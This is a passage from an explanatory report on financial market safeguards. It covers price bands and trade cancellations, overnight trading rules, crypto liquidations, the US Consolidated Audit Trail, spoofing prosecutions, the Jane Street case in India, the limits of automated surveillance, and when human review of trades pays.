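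This kind of uncertainty can make a crash worse. A trader might buy 1,000 shares at $12 during a collapse and sell them at $18 a minute later, for a profit of $6,000. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader has sold 1,000 shares without owning them. Buying them back at the recovered price of $20 turns the profit into a $2,000 loss. A trader who fears this may not bid at all during a crash, when bids are most needed.

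Exchanges cut back their own discretion to cancel trades soon after the crash, and again in 2022. Under the rule set out in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE National, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2022), a trade inside the price bands during regular hours stands, with few exceptions. An exchange can still review a trade if the bands did not apply to it, for example because of a fault in processing them, or if a fault in the exchange's own systems let it execute outside the bands. In a few situations, such as a new listing, an exchange officer may also decide that the reference price was wrong. The argument for the change is that preventing a bad trade is better than undoing it, though this depends on the bands being set correctly.

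### Bands around the wrong price

On August 24, 2015, US shares opened sharply lower, though the S&P 500 did not reach the 7 percent threshold. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Many of these pauses served little purpose because, when a fund did not trade in its opening auction, the processors set its first reference price of the day at the midpoint between the first bid and the first offer.

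If a fund closed at $50 and opened with a panicky bid of $30 and an offer of $50, its price bands were centered on the midpoint of $40. Bands were twice as wide in the opening minutes then, so the fund could trade between $36 and $44. Buyers willing to pay a sensible $48 could bid only $44, and bids piled up there until the fund paused. The pause stopped the price from recovering. The exchanges later switched to the previous day's closing price in such cases. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that pauses fell by more than 75 percent.

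On the morning of June 3, 2024, the processor for NYSE-listed shares published faulty price bands, possibly because of a new software release, according to its operator's statement in The Stack. The errors triggered pauses in up to 40 shares and funds, the NYSE said in Fox Business' *NYSE technical trading glitch hits Berkshire Hathaway, others*. Class A shares in Berkshire Hathaway fell from about $622,000 to $185 within seconds. A correct 10 percent band would have blocked every trade below about $560,000. The operator fixed the problem by switching to a backup data center that still ran the previous version of the software, although going back to old code had made things worse at Knight.

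Berkshire's shares stayed halted for nearly two hours. The last published price was still $185 because the NYSE had not yet cancelled the bad trades, and market orders built up during the halt from many small investors hoping to buy at that price. Galik (2024) reports in *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024* that the shares reopened at $648,000, climbed to $741,971 in 98 seconds, and then dropped by more than $100,000 within seconds.

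These trades were inside the bands, which were working again. Based on the reopening price, the upper band would have been $712,800. But the reference price follows recent trades, and once it had risen about 4 percent, to $674,519, the bands allowed a trade at the peak. Bands that move with the market can therefore stop a jump within seconds but not a climb over a minute or two.

The NYSE cancelled all the Berkshire trades at or below $603,718.30 and allowed no appeal (Pringle, 2024, *Traders who scooped up Warren Buffett’s Berkshire Hathaway shares*). That cutoff is $622,390 less exactly 3 percent, the exchanges' guideline for expensive shares when price bands do not apply. Applying the same margin above $622,390 would have cancelled every trade above about $641,000, including the reopening auction. The exchanges decided that they had no power to cancel those trades because valid bands were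 in force by then. Interactive Brokers took over many of its customers' trades and lost about $48 million, according to its *IBKR Trading Notice* (2024).

Galik, who runs that broker, asked the SEC to restore some of the exchanges' discretion, narrow the bands for very expensive shares and make the reference price adjust more slowly after a fault. His firm had money at stake, and its customers had chosen orders with no price limit. More discretion would bring back the uncertainty that the 2022 rule removed, and whoever sold at $700,000 would now face it. The proposal to anchor the reopening to the last orderly price is stronger, because it would have limited the price rise without cancelling any trades. Exchanges have kept the rule on cancellations, which the Texas Stock Exchange's *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026) restated in July.

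### New rules for trading at night

The largest recent change is the extension of exchange trading into the night, when few people are watching. NYSE Arca, Nasdaq and other US exchanges were due to begin overnight trading at 9 p.m. on December 6, 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Off-exchange overnight trading made up 0.8 percent of volume that spring, and with so few orders, a modest one can move a price a long way.

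The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) provides for temporary price bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., based on the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20 percent below the lower of these two prices, and the upper band is 20 percent above the higher. A share that closed at $100 and rose to $110 on evening news could trade between $80 and $132 all night.

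Reaching a band overnight does not trigger a pause. The listing exchange may halt the share, but trading in it then stays closed until the night session ends. A person therefore has to decide overnight whether to stop trading, which software decides during the day. The exchanges copied the 20 percent figure from private venues that already trade at night. In the LULD Plan's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), they accept that fixed bands may stop prices from reflecting some real news. They plan to replace the fixed bands with moving ones once they have data. Nasdaq will also apply its rules on clearly erroneous trades at night.

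### A market with no common halt

Cryptocurrency exchanges operate around the clock in many countries, and no single authority can halt trading on all of them. Much of their business is in futures that customers buy largely with borrowed money. A customer who deposits $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position loses the whole deposit if the price falls by 10 percent. The exchange's software therefore liquidates, or sells, the position shortly before the price falls that far. Each sale can push the price down to the next customer's liquidation point.

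On October 10, 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Crypto exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions in about a day, the most on record, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to about $105,000, and some smaller tokens lost more than half their value within minutes. USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar, dropped to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance used its own price to value the USDe that customers had pledged as collateral, so its software liquidated some customers whose collateral had barely lost value on other exchanges. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation.

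A pause on Binance might have given its staff time to notice that the price of USDe had collapsed only on their exchange. It would have done less to limit the general fall, because customers unable to trade on Binance would have had good reason to sell elsewhere. Even if every exchange had halted, customers would still have owed the same money on the same positions, and would have faced liquidation when trading resumed unless they had added collateral during the halt. Lower limits on borrowing would have reduced the number of forced sales, and an exchange can set those without anyone else's agreement. It can also value collateral at an average of several exchanges' prices, which would have prevented many of the liquidations tied to USDe.

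## Surveillance after the trade

Price bands and trading halts respond to the size of a price move, whatever its cause. Surveillance is the search for that cause in order and trade records. Most of this work happens after the event and does not have to keep pace with the market, so people play a larger part in it than in the automatic controls.

### From order record to sanction

Suppose a client asks broker A to buy 10,000 shares. Broker A passes the order to broker B, whose algorithm splits it into 50 child orders and sends them to four exchanges. Each firm records what it received, sent, changed, cancelled or traded, along with the time, its own code and an order identifier. For US shares and options, these records go to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a central database run by a FINRA subsidiary. The subsidiary links the records by following the identifiers from one to the next, a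 method that the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls a "daisy chain approach". A regulator can then see that all 50 orders came from one client's decision.

The time stamps in trading records may not show investigators which of two brokers acted first. The SEC approved a plan in 2016 that let brokers' clocks differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds, so two brokers' clocks could be 100 milliseconds apart. Software can react hundreds of times in that interval.

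Software then searches the linked records for suspicious patterns, such as a large order that an account cancels just after trading in the opposite direction. Each match raises an alert. An analyst looks for an innocent explanation, then closes the alert or passes it to investigators, who can ask for the client's name, messages and computer code. Lawyers decide whether the evidence supports a case, which may end in a settlement or go before a court or tribunal.

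Published figures mostly cover the data collected at the start of surveillance and the enforcement cases brought at the end. The Consolidated Audit Trail took in 154 trillion events in 2024. In the fiscal year that ended that September, the SEC brought 431 new stand-alone enforcement cases, most of them on subjects other than trading, such as false accounts and fraudulent investment offers. Regulators seldom publish how many alerts their software raises or how many of these become investigations, so outsiders cannot tell at which step most of the suspicious trading is missed.

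### The US audit trail in 2026

The SEC proposed the consolidated audit trail on May 26, 2010, less than three weeks after the Flash Crash. The exchanges did not report it complete until July 2024. The SEC's older system, the electronic "blue sheets", covers only completed trades, so it cannot expose spoofing, which relies on orders that do not trade.

The 2016 plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) assumed 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. The 2024 total was more than ten times that. Options account for much of the growth. The median number of options quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. The SEC had estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. After cuts, CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) put the year's expenses at $156.4 million,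 or about one dollar per million events at 2024 volumes.

Brokers and exchanges have fought over who should pay for the CAT. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding model, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges shift their costs to brokers, according to *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. CAT LLC then had to budget for 2026 without revenue and expected its reserves to run out in the third quarter. In March 2026 the SEC approved an interim model that splits CAT costs for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Opponents have challenged that model in court too.

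Privacy is the other main dispute. The trail was originally supposed to hold customers' names, addresses and birth years, but the SEC dropped these requirements in stages, the last in January 2026. Regulators can still follow one customer across several brokers through a coded identifier. They have to ask a broker for the customer's identity, which adds a step to each investigation. The change should do little harm to detection, which depends on linking orders rather than on names.

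Under a cost-cutting measure from March 2026, the audit trail's operator may delete data older than three years, according to regalert.today's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty. Investigators can copy what they need once they have opened a case, but if a scheme comes to light in its fourth year, the earliest orders may already have been deleted.

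On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail and pay for it with money from Congress. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that exchanges and brokers would keep supplying substantially the same data. The public can comment until January 25, 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade group, supports the plan. The American Securities Association also supports it, and its president called the trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". FINRA (2026) had argued in June for keeping a consolidated trail.

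The plan would make one agency answerable for both the cost and the results. It would also make surveillance depend on annual funding from Congress. It would not settle whether the SEC may collect this much data at all, which a separate lawsuit disputes.

Even a well-funded audit trail would not cover futures, where Navinder Sarao and JPMorgan's traders placed their orders. CME keeps its own records, so if a trader misleads the futures market to profit on shares, someone still has to combine the two sets of data.

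### Proving intent when software places the orders

Suppose an order book shows 100 futures contracts on each side. A trader offers to sell 20 more at the best offer price, then adds bids for 600 slightly below the best bid. The book now shows 700 contracts to buy and 120 to sell, so other traders' software may expect the price to rise and buy the trader's 20 contracts. The trader then cancels the bids. If each contract sold for $12.50 more than it otherwise would have, the trader gains $250, and software can repeat the sequence hundreds of times a day.

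Honest market makers also cancel nearly all their orders, so a high cancellation rate proves little. Since 2010, US law has prohibited bidding or offering in futures "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Prosecutors therefore have to show what the trader intended when placing the order. If software placed the order, they look at what the people who designed or used the software wanted it to do.

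In November 2015, Michael Coscia, a futures trader from New Jersey, became the first person convicted under this provision. For about ten weeks in 2011, his software placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other. It cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, as soon as one of them began to trade, or once the small orders had traded in full. The programmer who wrote the software testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act like a decoy. On CME, about 36 percent of the small orders traded, compared with 0.08 percent of the large ones.

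Coscia argued on appeal that his large orders were real because anyone could have traded against them while they were in the market. He also compared them to common order types that cancel automatically. The appeals court answered in 2017 that lawful orders of those types are meant to trade unless some later condition occurs, but Coscia never wanted his large orders to trade. His program cancelled bids because somebody was about to accept them, whereas a market maker's program might cancel a bid because the futures price has dropped.

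The code was strong evidence because it specified in advance when orders would be cancelled. Low fill rates support a spoofing case but rarely prove it, since a cautious trader might also place large orders far from the market. Messages can show what the code was for. Sarao had asked for a function that would cancel an order when the market came close to it, and complained to a programmer that other traders kept trading against his spoof orders.

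The person who only wrote the program is much harder to convict. US prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company built software for Sarao. In 2019 a judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case. A function that cancels orders has many lawful uses, and its author may not know how a customer intends to use it.

Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, regulators can often penalize orders that are likely to give a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price without proving that anyone meant to mislead. This rule suits automated trading, but it also exposes a firm to a penalty for a pattern that its software produced by accident.

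### Warnings that did not stop Sarao or JPMorgan

By May 2010, the month of the Flash Crash, CME had contacted Sarao to remind him that his orders had to be genuine. Prosecutors alleged that he went on manipulating the market until 2015. British police arrested him that April. In January 2020, after he pleaded guilty, a US judge sentenced him to the time he had already spent in jail and a year of home detention, taking into account his autism and his help to the government.

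In September 2020, JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing in precious metals and US Treasury futures. The CFTC found that the bank's traders, including the heads of both desks, had placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders between 2008 and 2016. The traders entered orders largely by hand, so their conduct and chat messages were directly relevant to proving intent. In August 2022, a jury convicted the former head of the metals desk and its leading gold trader, and both received prison sentences.

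JPMorgan's main failure was not acting on the warnings it had. According to the CFTC, the bank's own surveillance system had raised alerts, CME and the CFTC had both made inquiries, and one of the bank's traders had alleged misconduct, but the bank did not investigate properly or stop the misconduct. Better pattern detection would have produced more warnings without making anyone act on them.

### Jane Street and the dispute over records

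On July 3, 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the US trading firm Jane Street of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, and temporarily barred it from trading in India. SEBI estimated the unlawful gains at about ₹48.43 billion ($567 million). It issued the order before hearing the firm's side.

SEBI's main example is January 17, 2024. The regulator alleges that Jane Street bought about ₹4,370 crore of bank shares and futures that morning, which pushed up the index, while it built an options position about seven times as large that would profit if the index fell. The firm sold the shares and futures later in the day. It lost about ₹62 crore on them and made about ₹735 crore on the options.

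A search for spoofing would not have found this, because the orders were meant to be filled and they were. SEBI has said it began its examination after press reports in April 2024 about a US lawsuit in which Jane Street accused former employees of taking a valuable Indian trading strategy to a competitor.

Jane Street calls its trading ordinary arbitrage. It says the shares were cheap compared with the prices implied by options, so it bought the shares and sold the equivalent exposure through options. SEBI considers the options position far too large for that explanation. The case will probably depend on whether the share purchases made sense without the options profit, and whether the price gap existed before the firm began to buy.

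Jane Street was still denying manipulation in October 2026 (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The firm also says that India's National Stock Exchange and SEBI itself had earlier looked into its trading and found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). Either those earlier reviewers missed a very large scheme, or SEBI has now raised a very expensive false alarm.

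The legal argument has so far been about documents. *Jane Street moves SAT, files case against SEBI* (Raj, 2025) reports that Jane Street appealed in September 2025 for access to records it says it needs for its defense. It wants order logs with counterparties, times, prices and quantities. SEBI replied that it had already supplied what it relied on, and that the counterparties' identities were irrelevant because it did not allege collusion. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) reports that SEBI called the amount of data requested "absurd". Jane Street has the strongest case for the times and prices, which could show whether the gap came first. The counterparties' names would add little to an arbitrage defense.

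On October 21, 2026, the tribunal reserved its decision on access to the records, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). The tribunal has not ruled on the manipulation allegations, and SEBI says it is still investigating. The firm may trade again because it placed the disputed ₹4,843 crore in escrow.

### When software chooses what people see

Lynn Martin, the NYSE's president, said in 2025 that the exchange has to watch all its messages and "can't do that with a bunch of humans". Roytburg reports that the exchange uses AI throughout its regulatory work to look for misconduct. Martin is right that there are too many messages for people to watch, but that does not show how accurate the AI is.

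*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) illustrates possible surveillance errors using simulated trading. A computer searched for manipulative trading patterns that would avoid a set of fixed surveillance rules. The rules flagged none of 2,400 test sessions that used these patterns, while a detector trained on examples flagged all of them. The detector also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, legitimate market maker, but none of 400 sessions by four other legitimate traders.

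The detector had trained on patterns from the same family, which makes its perfect score less impressive. The fixed rules also did better when Nandi and colleagues replayed some of the evasive patterns on recorded share prices, which were more realistic conditions. The rules caught more than half of the sessions, although a new search on those prices lowered that number again.

Even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work when manipulation is rare. The trained detector wrongly flagged 15 of 500 legitimate sessions, or 3 percent. Imagine 100,000 real sessions, of which 100 are manipulative, and a detector that catches all 100 but has the same false alarm rate:

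0.03 × 99,900 ≈ 3,000 false alerts.

Only about one alert in 31 would be genuine. One analyst, spending 20 minutes on each alert, would need about six months to review them all. Analysts could then start clicking through alerts, as Citigroup's trader did with the warnings.

Missed cases are harder to measure because nobody looks at sessions that raise no alert. If the detector catches only 50 of the 100 manipulative sessions, the other 50 are hidden among about 97,000 unflagged sessions. An analyst who checks 300 unflagged sessions at random has about a one in seven chance of finding even one manipulative one. The analyst would learn almost nothing about how much the software misses from a clean sample of that size.

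A firm's report of zero alerts can be just as uninformative. In one of the simulator's settings, a surveillance rule was set to go off when an account's waiting orders at the best prices reached three times the normal amount. A pre-trade control capped those orders at twice the normal amount, so the rule could never go off, whatever the trader intended.

EU rules require firms and exchanges to apply "an appropriate level of human analysis" when they look for market abuse. Careful review of each alert may satisfy this requirement, but the analyst sees only the trading that the software flags. If a firm then trains the next version of the software on analysts' verdicts, that version learns only from the kinds of trading that the last one flagged. Tips from other traders and complaints from clients help because they do not depend on the software's alerts. Firms can also insert known examples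 of manipulation into the records and count how many reach an analyst. This tests the whole process, including the analyst, but only for schemes that someone has already thought of.

### Deterrence and delay

Surveillance cannot prevent the first manipulative trade, so much of its value depends on whether traders expect to face punishment.

| Case | Conduct | First charge or penalty | Time between them |
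|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia | From August 2011 | July 2013, fines by US and UK regulators | About 2 years |
| Sarao | From June 2009 | April 2015, arrest | Nearly 6 years |
| JPMorgan, as a firm | From 2008 | September 2020, settlement | About 12 years |
| Jane Street (alleged) | SEBI's example from January 2024 | July 2025, interim order | About 18 months |

These are all cases that regulators pursued, so they do not show how long undetected schemes last.

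A penalty deters a firm that cares only about money if p × S > G, where G is the gain, S the total payment if regulators catch the firm, and p the chance that they do. JPMorgan's $920 million included $172 million to surrender its gains. On those figures, spoofing would have paid whenever the chance of getting caught was below

$172 million ÷ $920 million ≈ 19 percent.

Delay weakens the penalty. If the payment came eight years after the gain, a discount rate of 5 percent a year reduces the $920 million to about $623 million at the time of the trading and raises the threshold to about 28 percent. The calculation leaves out prison, which individual traders probably fear more than a fine that their employer pays. But a trader may collect bonuses for years and leave before the regulator investigates.

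The greater harm from delay is that the conduct continues. JPMorgan's traders went on for about eight years and Sarao for nearly six, while other people traded at distorted prices. The settlement set aside $312 million for JPMorgan's victims, but it is hard to work out years later who lost what on each trade.

There is little evidence that enforcement deters others. In September 2026 SEBI took action against two related Indian entities over trades that allegedly distorted futures prices to profit on options. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) likened the pattern to the Jane Street case. The new case would be evidence against deterrence only if the trading took place after the July 2025 order against Jane Street.

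Regulators can shorten the delay by acting before they finish investigating, as SEBI did. Its order stopped the disputed trading at once and secured the money in case Jane Street has to repay it. But SEBI issued the order before the firm had a hearing, and more than a year later Jane Street still has ₹4,843 crore tied up over an allegation that no tribunal has tested.

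## Where people still decide individual trades

Surveillance analysts judge trades that have already happened. In some markets people still judge each trade beforehand, and they usually negotiate its terms as well as approve it. They can do this because the trades are few and large. ISDA's *SwapsInfo First Quarter of 2026 Review* (2026), from the derivatives industry's trade body, counts 1.1 million interest rate derivatives trades reported under US rules in that quarter, or about 18,000 per working day. The average trade had a notional value of $158 million, which is the amount on which the parties calculate interest, not the amount they could lose. If each trade took ten minutes to review, the market would need

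18,000 trades × 10 minutes ÷ 480 minutes in a working day = 375 people.

Reviewing the NYSE's messages on its peak day would have taken about 51 million people, even at one second per message.

| Trade | What a person decides | What software then does |
|---|---|---|
| Large block of shares | Whether to reveal the order, to whom, and what discount to accept | Reports the trade, and resells in small child orders any shares the broker bought for itself |
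| Less liquid corporate bond | Which dealers to ask, and which price to accept | Records and reports the trade, and sends it for settlement |
| Complex option or derivative | The contract's terms and the price of the whole package | Recalculates its value as markets move, and helps hedge the risk with standard contracts |
| NYSE closing auction | When to add, change or cancel a client's order, and sometimes how to run the auction | Publishes the balance of orders and matches them at one price |
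| Investment fund's holdings | What to own and how much | Splits each order and chooses the time, price and venue of each piece |

Fund managers' choices of what to buy and sell are the most familiar of these decisions, but people do not make all of them. An index fund buys whatever its index contains, and firms such as Two Sigma rely on models.

### Why a person handles a $50 million bond sale

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell $50 million of one company's bonds. The fund's trader has to find a dealer, usually a bank, that will buy them with its own money and resell them later.

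The trader has few prices to go by. A large company may have dozens of bonds outstanding, each with its own interest rate and repayment date. Just over 11,000 US corporate bonds traded on an average day in April 2026, according to Coalition Greenwich. The DESK's *E-trading flat as US credit volumes balloon* gives an average of 128,141 trades a day for 2025. That works out to about a dozen trades a day, on average, for each bond that traded. The average trade was for $398,000. The last price may be days old and come from a much smaller sale, which makes it a poor reference for an automatic price collar. The trader has to judge a fair price from similar bonds and from what dealers are saying.

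Asking for prices also reveals the order. If the trader asks five dealers, the four that lose still know that someone is selling $50 million of the bond. They may sell their own holdings or lower their bids, which would make the bonds harder for the winner to resell. The winner will expect this and bid less. If the leak lowers the price by 0.3 percent, it costs the fund $150,000. Asking only one dealer limits the leak but gives that dealer no competition, so the trader has to choose how many dealers to ask, and which ones.

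That choice depends partly on trust. A dealer will want to know whether the $50 million is the whole order. If the fund says yes and sells another $50 million the next day, the dealer may lose money on the first purchase and bid less in future. The trader remembers which dealers seemed to tell others about earlier orders. Software can rank dealers by their past prices, but a promise about tomorrow's orders is harder to record as data.

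When CME closed almost all its futures pits in July 2015, some floor traders objected that its electronic platform could not easily handle their more complicated trades, according to Gousgounis and Onur (2016). Soybean brokers, for example, traded soybean futures against futures on the oil and meal that processors make from the beans, sometimes in non-standard ratios. A missing software feature is a weak reason to keep people, because developers can add it. Trades in derivatives written for one client's needs are harder to automate. Unlike a plain bond, such a contract has no standard terms, so the two sides must first agree on what they are trading.

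An investment manager has a legal duty to act in its clients' interests, but this seldom requires a person to choose each price. A trader who can explain why a dealer got the order helps the firm show that it met the duty, but software can also help by keeping a complete record of the quotes it received. Firms remain responsible when software trades for them, so they still need good records and someone to answer for the result.

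### When review is worth its cost

The high value of each decision is the most general reason for human review. Review pays when

e × d × L > a + w

where e is the chance that the proposed trade contains an error, d the chance that the reviewer catches it, L the loss if nobody does, a the cost of the reviewer's attention, and w the expected cost of delay. The table applies this to the bond sale and to a child order for 100 shares at $20. It assumes that an error costs 1 percent of the trade's value and that a reviewer costs $300 an hour. All the figures are invented.

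| | $50 million bond block | 100-share child order |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error, e | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of catching it, d | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Loss from an error, L | $500,000 | $20 |
| **Expected loss prevented** | **$5,000** | **$0.001** |
| Attention, a | $100 for 20 minutes | $0.42 for 5 seconds |
| Delay, w | $500 | $0.10 |
| **Cost of review** | **$600** | **$0.52** |

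Reviewing the bond sale prevents losses worth about eight times the cost of the review. For the child order, review costs about 500 times as much as the losses it prevents. Even if one child order in 50 were wrong, reviewing each one would save only 20 cents on average, less than the cost of the reviewer's five seconds.

If losses and delay costs rise in proportion to the size of a bond trade, the same figures give a break-even point of about $1.1 million. The average corporate bond trade in June 2026 was $448,000, according to The DESK's *Nearly half of US credit e-traded in June* (2026), so by that standard a typical trade is too small to justify 20 minutes of a trader's time.

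Reviewing a large order is worthwhile only if the reviewer has a reasonable chance of catching an error. In 2022, a Citigroup trader confirmed a $444 billion basket without noticing the mistake, so the chance of catching it was close to zero, however large the possible loss. A bond trader comparing several dealers' bids has a better chance, because the bids come from people who did not see the trader's own estimate.

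The test also treats each error as separate. Knight's router repeated one error about 4 million times, and the total loss would easily have justified a person's attention. But that person needed to stop the router, which did not require reviewing individual orders. Firms deal with repeated errors mainly by setting automatic limits and approving strategies before release.

### What happened when the NYSE closed its floor

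The calculation assumes that people catch errors or otherwise improve a trade. Researchers had a rare chance to test this when the NYSE closed its trading floor on March 23, 2020, because of COVID-19 and continued trading electronically.

Floor brokers still worked on the New York Stock Exchange floor, along with designated market makers, the successors of the specialists. The market makers had to use algorithms to maintain quotes during the day, but could run the opening and closing auctions by hand. NYSE's *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021) argues that running auctions by hand adds human judgment when a price is especially hard to determine. These auctions handled more than $37 billion of trading a day in early 2025, Basar reported.

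Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, could not simply compare the NYSE before and after the closure, because the pandemic was disrupting every market. They used a method called difference-in-differences, with shares listed on the fully electronic Nasdaq exchange as the comparison:

effect of closure = (NYSE after − NYSE before) − (Nasdaq after − Nasdaq before).

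Suppose trading costs rose from 4 to 9 cents per $100 on the NYSE and from 4 to 8 cents on Nasdaq. The method would attribute 4 cents of the NYSE's increase to the pandemic and 1 cent to the closure.

The researchers measured effective spreads, which show how far trades take place from the midpoint between the best bid and offer. They also measured pricing errors, the temporary gaps between a share's price and an estimate of its underlying value. Both rose for NYSE shares compared with Nasdaq shares. *Not so fast, robots* (Manne, 2023) reports that pricing errors increased by 2 to 6 percent, so a typical error of 10 cents would have become 10.2 to 10.6 cents. The effect on any one trade is small, but it could add up across a whole exchange.

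An earlier version of the study, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, also found higher volatility. The effects were strongest around the opening and closing auctions, when trading is least routine.

The floor reopened in stages, which helped the researchers look for the cause. About 80 floor brokers, a quarter of the total, returned on May 26, according to SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened*, while the auctions stayed electronic. Mondo Visione's *NYSE Trading Floor Opens To Designated Market Makers* (2020) reported that some market makers returned on June 17 and could again run auctions by hand, but could not accept spoken bids and offers. Brogaard and colleagues concluded from the differences between the two stages that meeting in person helps people pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch told Manne that clients get better results when they can give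 a broker some latitude.

The study is good evidence that closing the floor made trading somewhat worse, with two caveats. Nasdaq lists more technology companies, and the pandemic did not affect all industries equally. If the matching of shares missed some of that difference, the estimated effect of closing the floor would wrongly include it. The closure also removed both the floor's people and their special trading rights, so the overall effect does not isolate the value of human judgment.

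### Habit, rules and fees

People may remain in a market because its rules favor them. Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, studied the NYSE's closing auction, where ordinary traders had to submit their orders by 3:50 p.m. and could not normally change them afterward. Clients using a floor broker could add, change or cancel orders, called D-Orders, until ten seconds before the 4:00 close. D-Orders made up about a third of the auction's volume, and the exchange left them out of its published forecasts of the closing price until 3:55.

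Hu and Murphy used the same floor closure, which stopped all D-Orders, and the same comparison with Nasdaq. They found that the auction generally improved during the closure. The volume of matched orders published at 3:55 rose from 56 to 84 percent of the final figure, the forecast price moved closer to the final one, and fewer orders went unmatched. These gains disappeared when the floor brokers returned on May 26. Market makers were still working remotely then and auctions were still electronic, so the halt in D-Orders is a much more likely cause of the gains than the loss of manual auctions.

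Part of this improvement is almost automatic, because forecasts become more accurate when nobody can submit large orders after everyone else has finished. More accurate forecasts do not prove that the closing price is better, but Hu and Murphy also found that, between 2011 and 2018, about two-thirds of the price change in an NYSE closing auction reversed by the next morning, compared with one-third on Nasdaq. This suggests that late orders were pushing prices away from their proper level. The later version of *Vestigial Tails?*, published in *Management Science*, links the stronger reversals to large last-minute imbalances, particularly in shares where high floor-broker fees may have discouraged competition.

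Markets Media's *Are Designated Market Makers Really Better in Stressed Markets?* reports that in the week the NYSE closed its trading floor in March 2020, price swings in the last five minutes of trading shrank on both the NYSE and Nasdaq, but shrank more on Nasdaq. This suggests that the NYSE's close may have been less stable without the floor, though one week is a very short test.

Hu and Murphy suggest a way to reconcile their results with those of Brogaard and colleagues. The floor brokers' privileges at the close may partly subsidize market-making firms that must also quote narrow spreads during the day. Closing the floor could then make the auction more predictable and daytime trading more expensive, even if human judgment added nothing to either. This is only a possibility, and it does not fit easily with the finding that the harm was greatest around the auctions.

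The NYSE also has a financial reason to keep the floor. Hu and Murphy estimated that D-Orders brought it between $52 million and $101 million in fees in 2018. Clients chose to pay these fees, sometimes at more than twice the ordinary rate, so they evidently valued the service. But they were paying largely for permission to change an order late, and an exchange could sell the same permission for orders handled by software. Manne notes that the NYSE was the only one of 13 US exchanges still using human floor traders.

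Cboe's options floor in Chicago is a slightly better sign that customers want people involved in trading. Cboe ran its market electronically for three months in 2020 and then reopened the floor, according to Abdel-Qader's *Cboe Opens Chicago Outcry Trading Floor After 3-Month Closure* (2020). Its chief executive, Ed Tilly, had said that the floor would close when customers no longer found it useful, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* (2020). Traders who went back had just tried electronic trading, although some may have returned out of habit.

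Rules and fees probably explain much of the human role in the NYSE's closing auction. They explain less in corporate bonds, where no exchange reserves the best access for people and a fund can either phone a dealer or trade on a screen.

### Which decisions are disappearing

Electronic trading accounts for about half of US investment-grade bond trades, up from 8 percent in 2013, according to a report listed in Coalition Greenwich's *In the news*. Investment-grade bonds come from companies that rating agencies consider relatively safe, and high-yield bonds come from riskier ones.

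| US market | Period | Electronic share of volume | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | October 2026 | 61% | Jakubowski |
| Investment-grade corporate bonds | June 2026 | 53% | The DESK |
| High-yield corporate bonds | June 2026 | 34% | The DESK |
| Municipal bonds | 2025 | 18.7% | Bond Case Briefs |

Electronic trading in US government bonds reached a two-year high (Jakubowski, 2026, *US Treasury electronic trading hits two-year high as volumes surge*). Bond Case Briefs' *US Muni Market Expands, Automation Trails* (2026) reports that the electronic share of municipal bond trading rose by only 0.6 percentage points in 2025. The electronic share of investment-grade corporate bond trading has grown in steps, with little change from 2015 to 2017, in 2019 and 2020, or between 2024 and 2025.

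Even large corporate bond trades increasingly go through electronic requests for quotes or portfolio trades. These methods handled about 35 percent of investment-grade blocks of $5 million or more by the end of 2025, up from 7 percent a little less than a decade earlier, according to a Barclays analysis in Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Is Trusting Bots With Biggest Corporate Bond Trades* (2026).

A trade can be electronic without being automated. In an ordinary request for quotes, the trader still chooses which dealers to ask and which quote to accept, and the electronic system replaces only the phone calls. The percentages in the table therefore overstate how many decisions people no longer make.

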